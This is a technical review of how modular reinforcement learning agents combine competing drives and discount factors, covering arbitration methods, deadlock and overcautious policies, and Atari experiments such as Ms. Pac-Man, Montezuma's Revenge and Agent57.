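- Scale invariance: multiplying one module's Q-values by a positive number doesn't change the choice.
- Non-dictatorship: no module gets its way all the time.

With three or more actions, no combination rule has all five properties. This follows from treating the modules as voters and applying the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about collective decisions, in a version that Kevin Roberts published in 1980. Summing, W-learning and the highest-value rule are not scale-invariant. Counting points is, but adding a third action can change which of the other two ranks higher.

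Arrow's theorem has a further premise that the list of five properties leaves implicit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, the result must always be an ordering of the alternatives, never a cycle. An agent strictly needs less than this, since it only has to pick one action in each state.

### Giving an arbitrator its own reward

Bhat and colleagues suggested giving up non-dictatorship and adding a "benevolent dictator" to choose between modules, but did not specify how it should decide. Simpkins and Isbell supplied an algorithm, Arbi-Q, in which the dictator is another reinforcement learner. At each step:

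1. The arbitrator observes the state and picks a module, using its own Q-values for obeying each one.
2. The chosen module picks the action, usually its favorite and sometimes a random one for exploration.
3. Every module updates its values from its own reward, and the arbitrator updates its values from a separate reward that the designer has written.

The arbitrator never uses the modules' Q-values, so multiplying a module's reward by ten doesn't affect the arbitrator's decisions. The designer must instead write a reward for the arbitrator that specifies how to trade off the drives. In the two-drive example, if that reward were simply the sum of the drives' rewards, the arbitrator would learn to follow the impatient module. If the reward were larger for going north than for going east, it would learn to follow the patient one.

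Simpkins and Isbell tested Arbi-Q in the rabbit's world. Its arbitrator received a reward of 1 for a meal, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. Multiplying the wolf module's reward by ten had lowered the summing agent's score, but it did not lower Arbi-Q's. Arbi-Q scored about as well as the summing agent did with comparable rewards, and it did equally well with Sarsa and Q-learning modules.

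However, the score in this test was identical to the arbitrator's reward, so Arbi-Q trained directly on the measure used to compare the agents, while the summing agent had only the modules' rewards. Simpkins and Isbell also point out that Arbi-Q can only take an action that some module proposes, so it can miss a good compromise.

In *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021) tested Arbi-Q on a version of the rabbit's world, a racetrack task and the Atari game Qbert. Reward scale did not affect it, as claimed, but it learned slowly and settled on worse policies. In their version of the rabbit's world, the predator follows the rabbit almost all the time, so the rabbit can get killed when the food module has control and leaves the food uneaten when the predator module does.

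Gupta and colleagues' own method, GRACIAS, keeps an arbitrator with its own reward, but the arbitrator learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each module in each state. The agent then adds up the weighted Q-values, so it can again choose actions that compromise between modules. GRACIAS learned good policies across the reward scales they tried. Ordinary summing also did well in the two simpler tasks when the reward scales suited it, but it failed to learn a good policy in Qbert even after long training. They think it failed because a module's importance changes from state to state.

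Weights that vary by state could also help when drives have different horizons. An arbitrator could learn to give the longer-horizon drive more weight near its goal and less far away, which no constant multiplier can do. The arbitrator would have to learn this from its reward. Gupta and colleagues did not test this, since their equations use one γ for all modules.

### Does ignoring reward scale remove the horizon?

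Simpkins and Isbell used γ = 0.9 for every algorithm, so their experiment shows only that Arbi-Q tolerates a change in reward scale, not a change in horizon. Multiplying a module's rewards by ten multiplies all its Q-values by ten and leaves its highest-valued action the same in every state, but changing γ can change that action, as it does for the module that chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 later. With γ = 0.9, that module always proposes the immediate reward, so an Arbi-Q arbitrator can choose to wait only if another module proposes waiting.

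Going straight to the food is the best policy for the rabbit's food module at any γ above 0, so Arbi-Q should be insensitive to that module's horizon, apart from any effect on how fast the module learns. In general, Arbi-Q is insensitive only to changes in γ that don't change any module's best action.

The two kinds of insensitivity can differ greatly. For example, suppose the agent multiplies the modules' Q-values for each action instead of adding them. If all the Q-values are positive, multiplying one module's values by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the agent's choice doesn't change. This rule meets all the premises except universality, because it doesn't work when Q-values can be negative, as they can for the wolf module.

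When the drives' returns are multiplied, the choice depends on each gap as a share of that drive's return. In the two-drive example, missing one reward lowers the patient drive's return by 0.1 out of 10, or 1%, and the impatient drive's by 0.5 out of 5, or 10%. The products are 45 for north and 49.5 for east, so the agent goes east, which the impatient drive favors. For any steady reward r, the share is r divided by r/(1−γ), which is 1−γ. The size of the reward cancels out, leaving only the discount factor, which sets the horizon. The agent would still go east if the impatient drive's reward were a thousand times smaller. For a wrong step on the way to a goal, the share is 1−γ² at every distance, which is 2% for the patient drive and 19% for the impatient one.

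An arbitrator also adds its own discount factor. In Simpkins and Isbell's reward, a meal is worth 0.5 more than an ordinary step and meeting the wolf 0.5 less, so the two cancel if they happen at the same time. But with the arbitrator's γ of 0.9, it takes three meals ten steps away to outweigh meeting the wolf now, and only two with γ = 0.99. Simpkins and Isbell report an undiscounted average score per step, so even this arbitrator learns a somewhat different trade-off from the one they measure.

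### An agent with four bodily needs

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compares a summing agent with a single network on a task modeled on hunger, thirst and similar needs. The agent moves around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. It has an internal level for each resource, which rises when the agent finds some of that resource and falls by 0.004 at every step. All four levels start at 0.5, and the agent tries to keep them at 5. It learns during a single run of 30,000 steps.

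The reward at each step is the reduction in the agent's deficit, a measure of how far its levels are from 5. The single network learns from one deficit that covers all four levels. The modular agent has four smaller networks, each learning from the deficit in one level, and adds their Q-values. Both agents have about 1.09 million adjustable parameters.

Dulberg and colleagues tried a range of discount factors on the single network, found that 0.5 worked best, and used it for all four modules. This choice could only favor the single network. It also gave every drive an effective horizon of two steps, so the experiment compares architectures and not horizons.

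The type of reward also changes what a longer horizon would do. Let D₀ be the present deficit and D₁, D₂ and so on the later ones. The return is then

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1−γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The weights on the later deficits add up to 1 for any γ. Permanently lowering the deficit by 1 is therefore worth 1 to both a patient drive (γ = 0.99) and an impatient one (γ = 0.9), whereas a lasting reward of 1 per step would be worth 100 to the patient drive and 10 to the impatient one. If the modules in this design had different discount factors, the patient ones would look further ahead, but their deficits would not get more total weight.

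In the first comparison, the modular agent needed almost no deliberate exploration. Agents usually begin with many random actions and gradually reduce them. The single network improved as this phase grew longer, up to 10,000 steps, while the modular agent matched or beat the best single networks with a phase of one step. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the modules' conflicting preferences provide exploration, because when one need determines where the agent goes, the other modules learn about places they would not have chosen.

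In the second comparison, one internal level was fixed at 20 halfway through the run in 50 agents of each kind. The modular agent kept its other three levels steady. The single network's levels were disturbed and did not clearly recover.

The deficit formulas may explain part of this second result. Each module's deficit is the square of its level's distance from 5, while the single network's is the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of all four distances. Before the change, moving one level from a distance of 1 to 0, with the others on target, earns either agent a reward of 1. With one level stuck at a distance of 15, the same improvement still earns the modular agent 1, but it earns the single network only √50,626 − √50,625, or about 0.002. If the fixed level stayed in the formula, the single network lost nearly all its reward for meeting the other three needs, and an agent with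 any architecture might have struggled to learn from the little that remained.

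## Why can long horizons leave a modular agent stuck or overcautious?

A module can't value an action by assuming that it will follow its own policy afterward, as a single learner can, because the combination rule picks the next action and the other modules influence that choice. This matters more when the horizon is long. A drive with a steady reward gets 60% of its return from the present step at γ = 0.4 but only 1% at γ = 0.99, where almost all of its return depends on later actions.

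### Three assumptions about the next action

In their Multi-Advisor paper, Laroche and colleagues compare three assumptions a module can make. Each gives the module's updates a different target, where r is the reward:

| Assumption | Who picks the next action | Target of the update |
|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | The module itself | r + γ × the module's highest Q-value in the next state |
| Agnostic | Chance, with all actions equally likely | r + γ × the module's average Q-value in the next state |
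| Empathic | The combined agent | r + γ × the module's Q-value for the combined agent's choice |

The egocentric update is Q-learning, and the empathic one is close to Sarsa. Agnostic Q-values add up exactly, and so do empathic ones if each module can predict what the combined agent will do. The sum of egocentric Q-values is too high wherever the modules' best next actions differ. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses Russell and Zimdars's name for this error, the "illusion of control".

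### How waiting can get the highest score

An overestimate affects the agent's choice only if it raises some actions' totals more than others. Laroche and colleagues show that it can favor doing nothing. Suppose the agent can reach one goal worth r₁, reach another worth r₂, or wait for a step. Reaching either goal ends the task. Each of the two modules assigns full value to its own goal and 0 to the other, so the totals for the two goals are r₁ and r₂.

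If the agent waits, the first module assumes that the agent will take the first goal at the next step, which is worth γr₁ now. The second module assumes that the agent will take the second goal, worth γr₂. The total for waiting is therefore

γr₁ + γr₂ = γ(r₁ + r₂)

With two goals worth 1 each and γ = 0.9, waiting scores 1.8 and each goal scores 1. The agent waits, and because waiting leaves its state and Q-values unchanged, it waits forever. A single learner would avoid this mistake because it would value waiting at 0.9, since only one of the goals can be taken.

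The agent waits when γ(r₁ + r₂) exceeds the larger reward, that is, when γ exceeds the larger reward's share of the total. For equal rewards, the threshold is 0.5. At γ = 0.9, the agent gets stuck unless one reward is at least nine times the other, and at γ = 0.99 the ratio must be at least 99.

Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. They compare it to the paradox of Buridan's ass, a donkey that is equally hungry and thirsty and dies because it can't choose between food and water. A coin toss would settle the donkey's tie, but it wouldn't help the agent, because waiting scores strictly higher than pursuing either goal.

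### Deadlock on a map

In the two-goal example, reaching one goal rules out the other. An agent that moves around a map can usually reach every goal, but it can still get stuck because moving toward one goal may take it farther from the others.

Suppose three fruits each lie two steps from the agent, one to the north, one to the east and one to the west. A wall blocks the south, so the agent stays where it is if it tries to go that way. Each fruit is worth 1, and the agent would collect it on its second move, so that fruit's module values the agent's current position at γ.

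- If the agent walks into the wall, it loses a turn. Each fruit is then worth γ², for a total of 3γ².
- If it steps toward one fruit, that fruit is worth γ. The other two are now three steps away and worth γ³ each, for a total of γ + 2γ³.

Walking into the wall has the higher total for any γ between 0.5 and 1. At γ = 0.9, it scores 2.43 and moving scores 2.36, so the agent walks into the wall forever. At γ = 0.4, walking into the wall scores 0.48 and moving scores 0.53, so the agent goes to get a fruit.

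The action gaps explain the reversal. Compared with waiting, a step north gains γ(1−γ) for the northern fruit and loses γ²(1−γ) for each of the others, so each loss is γ times the gain. With two fruits left behind, the losses add up to 1.8 times the gain at γ = 0.9 and 0.8 times at γ = 0.4. These ratios are the same at any distance, as long as all the fruits are equally far away. With only two equally distant fruits in opposite directions, there is one loss, which is always smaller than the gain, so the agent moves.

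The agent can get stuck even if it can't stand still. In an earlier version of the paper, Laroche and colleagues place it in an open block of four cells surrounded by eight fruits. It could eat a fruit with its next move from any of these cells, but if γ is above 0.5, it keeps moving between the four cells and never eats.

### A bound that rules out deadlock

Laroche and colleagues prove that a state can't be an attractor if

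γ ≤ 1/(|A|−1)

where |A| is the number of available actions. The proof requires that actions have certain outcomes, that the agent can undo any action with its next one, and that no reward is negative.

To see why, group the modules by the action each prefers. Let S be the total value of the group with the most at stake, and T the total for all the other modules. If the agent takes the first group's preferred action, that group keeps S. The others lose at most two steps, one for the move and one to undo it, so they keep at least γ²T. Waiting would leave γS + γT. Acting is at least as good if

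S + γ²T ≥ γS + γT

which simplifies to S ≥ γT. There are at most |A|−1 other groups and none is worth more than S, so T is at most (|A|−1)S. The condition therefore holds whenever γ is no more than 1/(|A|−1).

With four actions, the bound is 1/3, which gives an effective horizon of only 1.5 steps. In practice the bound can be slightly looser, because an agent can stay put only if one of its actions allows it, and that action doesn't lead toward any goal. This leaves one fewer competing group, so the bound becomes 1/(|A|−2), or 0.5 with four actions, the same threshold as in the three-fruit example.

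The conditions on the bound matter. Laroche and colleagues' earlier version describes a car at the top of a hill with an equal goal on each side. The car rolls down faster than it can climb back up, so it can't undo a move in one step. It can therefore choose to stay at the top forever, although two goals on flat ground wouldn't trap it.

Some tasks need no bound on γ. If no action is ever worse for any module than losing a turn, no attractor can exist at any discount factor. Laroche and colleagues give the example of scheduling, where each module is responsible for the progress of one job. Work on one job delays the others but never sets them back. The agent therefore keeps making progress, though perhaps not in the best order.

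### Deadlock with unequal discount factors

These proofs give every module the same γ. The following extension to drives with different discount factors is original, and it starts from the two-goal example. The first module now values waiting at γ₁r₁ and the second at γ₂r₂, so waiting wins if γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ is more than the larger reward. If r₁ is the larger one, this becomes

r₁/r₂ < γ₂/(1−γ₁)

The right side is γ₂ times the first drive's effective horizon, so the horizon of the drive with the larger reward matters much more than the other drive's. Suppose one drive has γ = 0.99 and the other has γ = 0.9. If the long-horizon drive has the larger reward, the agent gets stuck unless that reward is at least 90 times the other. If the short-horizon drive has the larger reward, a ratio of 9.9 is enough.

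For two equal rewards, the agent avoids deadlock only if γ₁ + γ₂ is at most 1. If one drive has γ = 0.99, the other must have γ = 0.01 or less, so shortening one horizon helps little.

In the three-fruit example, unequal horizons help. If the module for the northern fruit has γ = 0.9 and the other two have γ = 0.99, a step north gains 0.09 for the northern module and loses less than 0.01 for each of the others, so the agent goes north. If all three modules had the same γ, either 0.9 or 0.99, it would walk into the wall. Once the northern fruit is gone, the remaining two can't trap the agent.

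The two examples differ in what a patient drive can lose. In the first example, reaching one goal destroys the other, and a patient drive has a large action gap when a loss is permanent. In the second, the only loss is a short delay, so the patient drives' action gaps are tiny.

### Why the other assumptions can make an agent overcautious

Agnostic modules can't cause this kind of deadlock, because they all assume the same future. But that future includes mistakes the agent would never make. Laroche and colleagues give the example of a bridge, which an agnostic agent would avoid because random steps would probably end in a fall.

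A longer horizon makes this worse. Suppose one of the agent's four moves brings a penalty of 10 and ends the task, while the other three leave it where it is. An egocentric module assigns no cost to staying there, because its estimate assumes that the agent will keep choosing a safe move. For an agnostic module, the expected discounted penalty is 2.5/(1−0.75γ). This is 3.6 at γ = 0.4, 7.7 at γ = 0.9 and 9.7 at γ = 0.99, almost the full penalty.

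Empathic modules avoid both problems if each one can observe the full state. Laroche and colleagues show that the agent then learns the best overall policy, in line with Russell and Zimdars's earlier result for Sarsa. But designers usually split the task so that each module can ignore most of the state, and such a module can't always predict what the combined agent will do. For example, a ghost module that observes only the player and one ghost can't predict when the player will turn toward a fruit. The player's moves near the ghost look partly random to the module, which makes it more cautious than necessary. The convergence proof also doesn't cover modules that observe only part of the state, although Laroche and colleagues never saw learning fail to converge in their experiments.

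### The Pac-Boy experiments

*Separation of Concerns in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2016) tests a modular agent on Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man. The agent moves in four directions through a maze with 76 positions. Each of 75 positions has a 50% chance of holding a fruit at the start, and two ghosts move at random. The agent receives a reward of +1 for eating a fruit and −10 for touching a ghost. The game ends when the agent has eaten all the fruit or after 300 steps. The agent has one module for each possible fruit and one for each ghost, and it adds up their Q-values.

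In that first study, the modular agent came close to the best possible score, and the single learners fell well short. But the agents differed in horizon as well as architecture, since the modular agent used γ = 0.4 and the single learners used γ = 0.9. Single learners can also be overcautious. One of them, a DQN adapted to handle large rewards, avoided the ghosts so strongly that it took much longer to eat the fruit.

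Laroche and colleagues then compared the three assumptions in the same maze. They trained each agent for a million steps. Perfect play would score 37.5 on average, and random moves score about −80.

| Assumption | γ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | 0.4 | Near-optimal, fastest to learn |
| Egocentric | 0.9 | Barely better than a simple linear learner |
| Agnostic | 0.9 | Better, but rarely ate all the fruit |
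| Empathic | 0.9 | Near-optimal after about 200,000 steps |

The egocentric agent with γ = 0.9 got stuck much as the theory predicts. It went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close, then dodged the ghost perfectly and kept ignoring the fruit. With γ = 0.4, the same agent passed close to the ghosts without being in danger and finished games about 20 steps sooner than the empathic agent. A γ of 0.4 is above the strict bound of 1/3 but below the relaxed bound of 0.5. Strictly speaking, neither bound covers the ghosts, because they move at random and bring penalties.

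The agnostic and empathic agents both had trouble with the last few fruits. Laroche and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to the ghost modules, whose values can outweigh those of the remaining fruit even when the ghosts are far away. In the earlier version of the paper, they also tried other discount factors for the empathic agent, and a value near 0.4 did better than 0.9. They explain that a lower γ helps the agent collect nearby fruit by reducing the ghosts' influence. This is more direct evidence about the horizon than the comparison between assumptions, but the improvement was small.

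They also report very good results, even at high γ, from combining egocentric ghost modules with empathic fruit modules. The ghost modules aren't overcautious because they compute values as if the player will dodge. They also can't create the usual deadlock, in which goals pull the player in different directions, because they only push the player away from ghosts.

In a separate test without trial-and-error learning, Laroche and colleagues calculated the exact egocentric values for a five-by-five grid with five fruits, then trained a neural network to reproduce them from 1,000 examples. The network learned these values more easily than the values of the best overall policy, but its performance fell sharply as γ approached 1. The drop came from the egocentric values themselves, so better learning wouldn't have prevented it.

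### What a short horizon costs

A low γ worked well in Pac-Boy partly because going to the nearest fruit is a nearly optimal strategy there, and partly because the rewards were exact. Laroche and colleagues repeated the experiment with random noise added to every module's reward at every step. The empathic agent with γ = 0.9 then did better than the egocentric agent with γ = 0.4, even when the empathic agent's noise had 100 times the variance.

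At γ = 0.4, a fruit five steps away adds only 0.01 to the return, about the typical size of the weaker noise. At γ = 0.9, it adds 0.59. Laroche and colleagues conclude that a fruit module can reliably detect its fruit only within a certain radius, which shrinks as γ falls or the noise grows. They expect the same problem when a module has to approximate its state or when actions have random outcomes. Because the two agents differed in both γ and their assumption, the test doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon. But the egocentric agent couldn't switch to a longer horizon, because it would get stuck again.

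### Ms. Pac-Man and the last pellets

In the Hybrid Reward Architecture paper, van Seijen and colleagues ran into overcaution on a larger scale in the full game of Ms. Pac-Man. Their agent learned a value for reaching each position on the map, under the agnostic assumption and with γ = 0.99 throughout. To get the Q-values for an object, it multiplied the values for the object's position by a fixed number: 10 for a pellet, 50 for a power pellet, 200 for a fruit, 1,000 for an edible ghost and −1,000 for a dangerous ghost. It then added up the results.

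The first version kept repeating the same bad route. Adding random values to the totals during the first 50 steps of each game fixed this, and the agent improved to about 10,000 points. Then its scores began to fall. Van Seijen and colleagues found that it had trouble finishing levels. When only a few pellets remained, the ghost values outweighed the pellet values. More training made the problem worse because the agent learned to avoid the ghosts more strongly.

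Every pellet the player eats removes a positive term from the total, while the ghosts' terms stay as large as before. Van Seijen and colleagues therefore normalized the combined values of all the point-earning modules to always range from 0 to 1, and cut the ghost multiplier from −1,000 to −10 to match. The last pellets could then influence the agent's choice as much as a full board. With this change, scores kept rising, and a bonus for rarely tried actions sped up learning.

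The final agent played from the game's usual starting position and from random points in a human player's games:

| Player | Usual start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier learning method | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Hybrid Reward Architecture | 25,304 | 23,770 |

In a further experiment, the agent reached the maximum score of 999,990 with an added module that memorized successful routes. This version took advantage of the game always starting the same way.

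Van Seijen and colleagues blame the failure on the scale of the ghost values, and their repair changed only that. They didn't test whether a shorter horizon would have prevented the failure, but a rough calculation suggests it could have helped. In a long straight corridor where the player moves left or right at random, the value of reaching a position falls by about 13% per step of distance at γ = 0.99 and by about 28% at γ = 0.95. A ghost's multiplier is 100 times a pellet's, so at γ = 0.99 the ghost has more influence than a single pellet unless it is at least 33 steps farther away than the pellet. At γ = 0.95, 15 steps are enough. The distances would differ in the game's branching mazes, but a shorter horizon would still reduce the range at which a ghost can outweigh the last pellet.

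In the paper's appendix, Van Seijen and colleagues tested different horizons in what appears to be the repaired agent. They tried γ = 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99 (effective horizons of 20, 33 and 100 steps) separately for the ghost modules and for the modules that earn points. Every combination scored well. With the scales balanced, longer horizons within this range tended to work better for the ghost modules, while the discount factor of the other modules mattered less.

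## What happened when reward streams were given different discount factors?

Van Seijen and colleagues changed the horizons of two groups of modules in their Ms. Pac-Man tests and saw only modest differences. A year later, a team mostly from OpenAI tried something similar with two drives, one for a game's score and one for novelty, and reported a large effect.

### Score and novelty in Montezuma's Revenge

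In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even under perfect play, so an agent that explores at random has little to learn from. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues added a reward for novelty. A fixed neural network with random weights converts each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. The novelty reward is the prediction error, which is high for unfamiliar screens and falls with experience.

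The agent learns by proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy's probabilities directly. After taking an action, the agent estimates that action's advantage and makes actions with positive advantages more likely. Separate value heads learn the score return and the novelty return, each with its own γ. The agent computes an advantage from each head and adds the two, so each drive's influence depends on its action gaps, as in a summing agent. The appendix lists a coefficient of 2 for the score reward and 1 for the novelty reward, but the published pseudo-code adds the advantages without these coefficients.

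The two returns also differ in that the score return stops at game over, while the novelty return continues into the next game. Burda and colleagues wanted the agent to take risks to reach new places, which it might not do if a game over cut off all future novelty reward. If the score return also continued, the agent could learn to collect an easy reward near the start, lose the game on purpose and repeat.

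They compared three pairs of discount factors:

| γ for score | γ for novelty | Effective horizons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 100 and 100 steps | Baseline |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 1,000 and 100 steps | Much better |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 1,000 and 1,000 steps | Worse than with novelty at 0.99 |

The agent picks an action every four frames, about 15 times a second, so 100 steps last about seven seconds and 1,000 steps last just over a minute.

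The longer novelty horizon did no harm when novelty was the only reward. Agents with γ = 0.999 found more rooms than agents with γ = 0.99, and in one run the agent found 21 of the first level's 24 rooms. But elsewhere in the paper, Burda and colleagues say the effect of γ in these runs was not significant.

Each result in the main comparison was an average of five runs with different random seeds. When the researchers reran the best setting with ten new seeds, performance was very different. They think a few early choices, such as going left or right from the first room, can decide how a run turns out, so outliers are common. The original runs also used an earlier version of the code, and the researchers recommend that later work be compared with the newer results. The main comparison is therefore weak evidence about the size of the effect, and even the direction of the effect needs to be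 replicated.

### Why might the longer score horizon have helped?

Having two value heads doesn't seem to explain the improvement. With both discount factors at 0.99 and both returns ending at game over, a single head did slightly better than two.

The longer horizon may have given the score more influence over the policy. A reward of 1 that lies 300 steps ahead is worth 0.05 at γ = 0.99 and 0.74 at γ = 0.999, so forfeiting it lowers the discounted return 15 times as much at the higher γ. This is much larger than the factor of 2 between the coefficients. Raising novelty's γ as well could then have restored some of its influence.

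Novelty can distract an agent from its task. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) used a small maze where randomly moving circles made the bottom corridor a constant source of novelty, while the goal was at the top. An agent trained on both novelty and goal rewards did worse than one trained on the goal reward alone. An agent that adjusted the balance between the two rewards during training did best. Burda and colleagues saw something similar in Montezuma's Revenge. Once their agent had collected every score reward it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or walking between laser gates. The score gives the agent little reason to prefer one action over another there, so its choices probably depend on the novelty reward.

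But a longer horizon doesn't necessarily strengthen novelty here, because the agent divides each novelty reward by the spread (the standard deviation) of the novelty returns. Whether this puts drives on an equal footing is a separate question, but it does cancel part of the horizon's effect. If novelty rewards vary independently from step to step, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the spread about 3 times as large. If they stay high or low for long periods, it can become 10 times as large. Dividing by the larger spread has these effects:

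- The gap for an immediate novelty reward shrinks to between a tenth and a third of its former size.
- The gap for a permanent change in novelty, which would otherwise grow tenfold, grows about threefold at most and may not grow at all.

The longer horizon could therefore have made novelty too weak in nearby choices rather than too strong. Burda and colleagues report that the longer horizon hurt exploration, which fits a weakened novelty drive at least as well as a dominant one.

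The division may also change how the agent treats a game over. Suppose the agent needs 200 steps to get back to unexplored territory, where it would receive a novelty reward of 1 per step. The delay reduces the novelty return by 87 at γ = 0.99 and by 181 at γ = 0.999. If the spread is ten times as large at the higher γ, dividing by it makes the second loss equivalent to 18 on the first scale. The novelty drive would then give the agent less reason to avoid a game over, although a game over would still end the score's return. The experiment didn't test this calculation.

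A second explanation is that the agent got better at credit assignment, which means learning which early actions led to a later reward. At γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away is discounted to less than 1% of its original value, so it has almost no effect on the score head, regardless of the other drive. Burda and colleagues tried a higher γ because earlier agents that learned this game from expert demonstrations had needed one. Their results with memory also fit this explanation. Agents with a recurrent network, which can remember earlier screens, did worse than agents without one when the score's γ was 0.99, but better when it was 0.999. However, these results come from separate experiments, and differences in the code or seeds may have contributed.

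Noisier estimates could explain why a longer novelty horizon hurt. The noise in a return grows with γ. Novelty rewards also fade as the predictor learns, so a 1,000-step return includes rewards that may have shrunk by the time the agent reaches them. The longer horizon did no damage in the novelty-only runs, which is evidence against this explanation. It doesn't rule the explanation out, because noise in the novelty advantages could hide differences between actions in expected score only when both drives were present.

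### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would include the missing combination of discount factors, 0.99 for the score and 0.999 for novelty. It would also control the drives' influence separately from their horizons. One group of agents would keep both discount factors at 0.99 and only increase the score's explicit weight. If this produced the same improvement, a longer horizon wouldn't be necessary.

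In another group, the experimenter would raise the score's γ to 0.999 but rescale both drives' advantages to have the same spread as in the baseline. If performance still improved, the improvement couldn't come from the score having more influence overall. It could still come from a shift in where the score has influence, because no single multiplier can match the baseline gaps at every delay.

Two further tests would help with the other explanations. Training agents on the score alone at both discount factors would show whether the longer horizon helps without a competing drive, provided these agents found enough rewards to learn from. Running more games in parallel would average out some of the noise without changing the true gaps, so if the harmful effect shrank with more data, that would suggest noise caused it. Burda and colleagues varied the number of parallel games from 32 to 1,024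 and found that agents with more games scored higher, but they only used γ at 0.999 for the score and 0.99 for novelty.

### Novelty weights and horizons in Never Give Up

*Never Give Up* (2020) describes an agent that learns 32 policies with one shared network. Each policy has its own novelty weight, β, and its own discount factor, and maximizes the discounted sum of

score reward + β × novelty reward

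The first policy gives no weight to novelty (β = 0) and has γ = 0.997, an effective horizon of 333 steps. The last has β = 0.3 and γ = 0.99, a horizon of 100 steps. The horizon gets about 4% shorter from each policy to the next, while β rises along an S-shaped curve, so most policies have a β near 0 or 0.3.

The paper pairs novelty rewards with a short horizon, which is enough for a policy to learn from them because they arrive at almost every step and vary over a small range. It gives the score-only policy the longest practical horizon because that policy's objective should be as close as possible to the undiscounted game score.

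Within each policy, both rewards share one γ. (The hyperparameter table also lists 0.99 for novelty and 0.997 for the score, the two ends of the range, but the equations use a single γ for the combined reward.) The horizon still affects the balance between the rewards. Suppose an agent with β = 0.3 can get a novelty reward of 1 now only by giving up a score reward of 1 in 300 steps. The novelty is worth 0.3 at any γ. The score reward is worth 0.41 at γ = 0.997 and 0.05 at γ = 0.99, so the agent chooses the score at γ = 0.997 and novelty at γ = 0.99. By this calculation, shortening the horizon of the exploratory policies makes them more exploratory than β alone would.

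The experiments don't isolate the effect of using different discount factors. The paper varies the number of policies, the largest β and the mix of training data, but keeps the same two extreme values of γ. In Montezuma's Revenge, the most exploratory policy had a shorter horizon than the score-only policy but averaged more points, about 16,800 compared with about 10,400. Since the two policies differ in both β and γ, the gap can't be attributed to either alone. The paper's explanation is that scoring higher requires reaching the second level through many moves that bring no immediate reward, some of them irreversible, so the score-only policy would need extremely long-term credit assignment to learn the same route.

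### Letting the agent choose a horizon in Agent57

*Agent57* (Badia, Piot et al., 2020) extended this design and produced the first learning agent to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the Atari benchmark. It raised the highest γ to 0.9999, an effective horizon of 10,000 steps. Across the first eight of the 32 policies, γ falls from 0.9999 to 0.997 while β stays below 0.002, so these policies differ almost entirely in horizon. Across the other 24, γ falls further to 0.99 as β rises to 0.3.

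A separate learning rule, called a bandit, chooses a policy for each game. It tries different policies and increasingly chooses those with the highest recent undiscounted scores. In Skiing, where the penalty for missing a gate arrives only at the end, the bandit quickly settled on a policy with a high γ. In Hero, it usually chose policies with high β and low γ. In Gravitar and several other games, it began with exploratory, short-horizon policies and later moved toward policies with longer horizons and less novelty-seeking.

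To test whether adapting the horizon helps, Badia and colleagues added the bandit to R2D2, an earlier agent that learns only from the score. With the bandit choosing its discount factor, R2D2 beat the human score in 54 games instead of 52. Its median score rose from about 1,460% to 2,360%, on a scale where random play is 0% and human play is 100%. This is stronger evidence about horizons than the comparisons in *Never Give Up*, because no novelty weight changed at the same time. But R2D2 has only one reward, so the improvement can't come from a shift between drives.

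Badia and colleagues say that a fixed γ of 0.9999 let R2D2 beat the human score in Skiing but made learning very unstable across the benchmark as a whole. The average Skiing score in their appendix, however, is −4,596, slightly below the human score of −4,337 and far above the random score of −17,098. The full Agent57 passed the human score in Skiing only after 78 billion frames. They attribute this slow progress to the high variance of returns at such a large γ.

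Agent57 also learns the score and novelty values with separate networks. Badia and colleagues prove that, for idealized updates, the two values add up exactly when γ is shared, because both networks evaluate the same policy. Removing the separate networks lowered the agent's average score on ten difficult games by more than 20%. According to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), the split was mainly meant to stop the two rewards' training updates from interfering with each other.

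An agent can therefore benefit from separate value functions without separate horizons. The agent in *When should agents explore?* (2021) has a second head for novelty but pursues novelty and score at the same γ of 0.997. The paper warns that learning the second head may itself help the network. An experiment that adds a second head and a second γ together can't separate their effects.

### Separate horizons for safety costs

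In safe reinforcement learning, the second stream is often a cost that the agent must keep below a limit. Reward and cost usually share the same γ, as in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Feinberg and Shwartz had already studied constrained problems with several discount factors in *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* (1995). In *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* (1999), they gave an algorithm for minimizing one discounted cost while keeping another, with its own discount factor, below a limit.

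Lengthening the cost's horizon by raising its γ also makes a fixed limit stricter, even if no explicit weight changes. Suppose a policy has a steady cost of 0.01 per step and the limit is 0.5. The discounted cost is 0.1 at γ = 0.9, which is within the limit, but 1 at γ = 0.99, which exceeds it.

Many robots and simulated agents use a safety critic, a value function that estimates the discounted probability of a future failure. *MESA* (2021) and *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2024) both give this critic its own discount factor. In the version in *MESA*, the critic learns toward

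c + γ_risk(1−c) × (expected risk at the next step)

where c is 1 if the present state violates a safety constraint and 0 otherwise. A violation stops the sum, so the result stays between 0 and 1.

*Bresa* (2025) applies this idea to robots whose tasks involve physical contact. The robot has one policy for the task and another for escaping danger, and it switches to the escape policy when the estimated risk of its next task action exceeds a threshold. The paper gives the risk a separate γ because danger depends on shorter-term effects than the task does. This explains the design choice but does not measure its effect.

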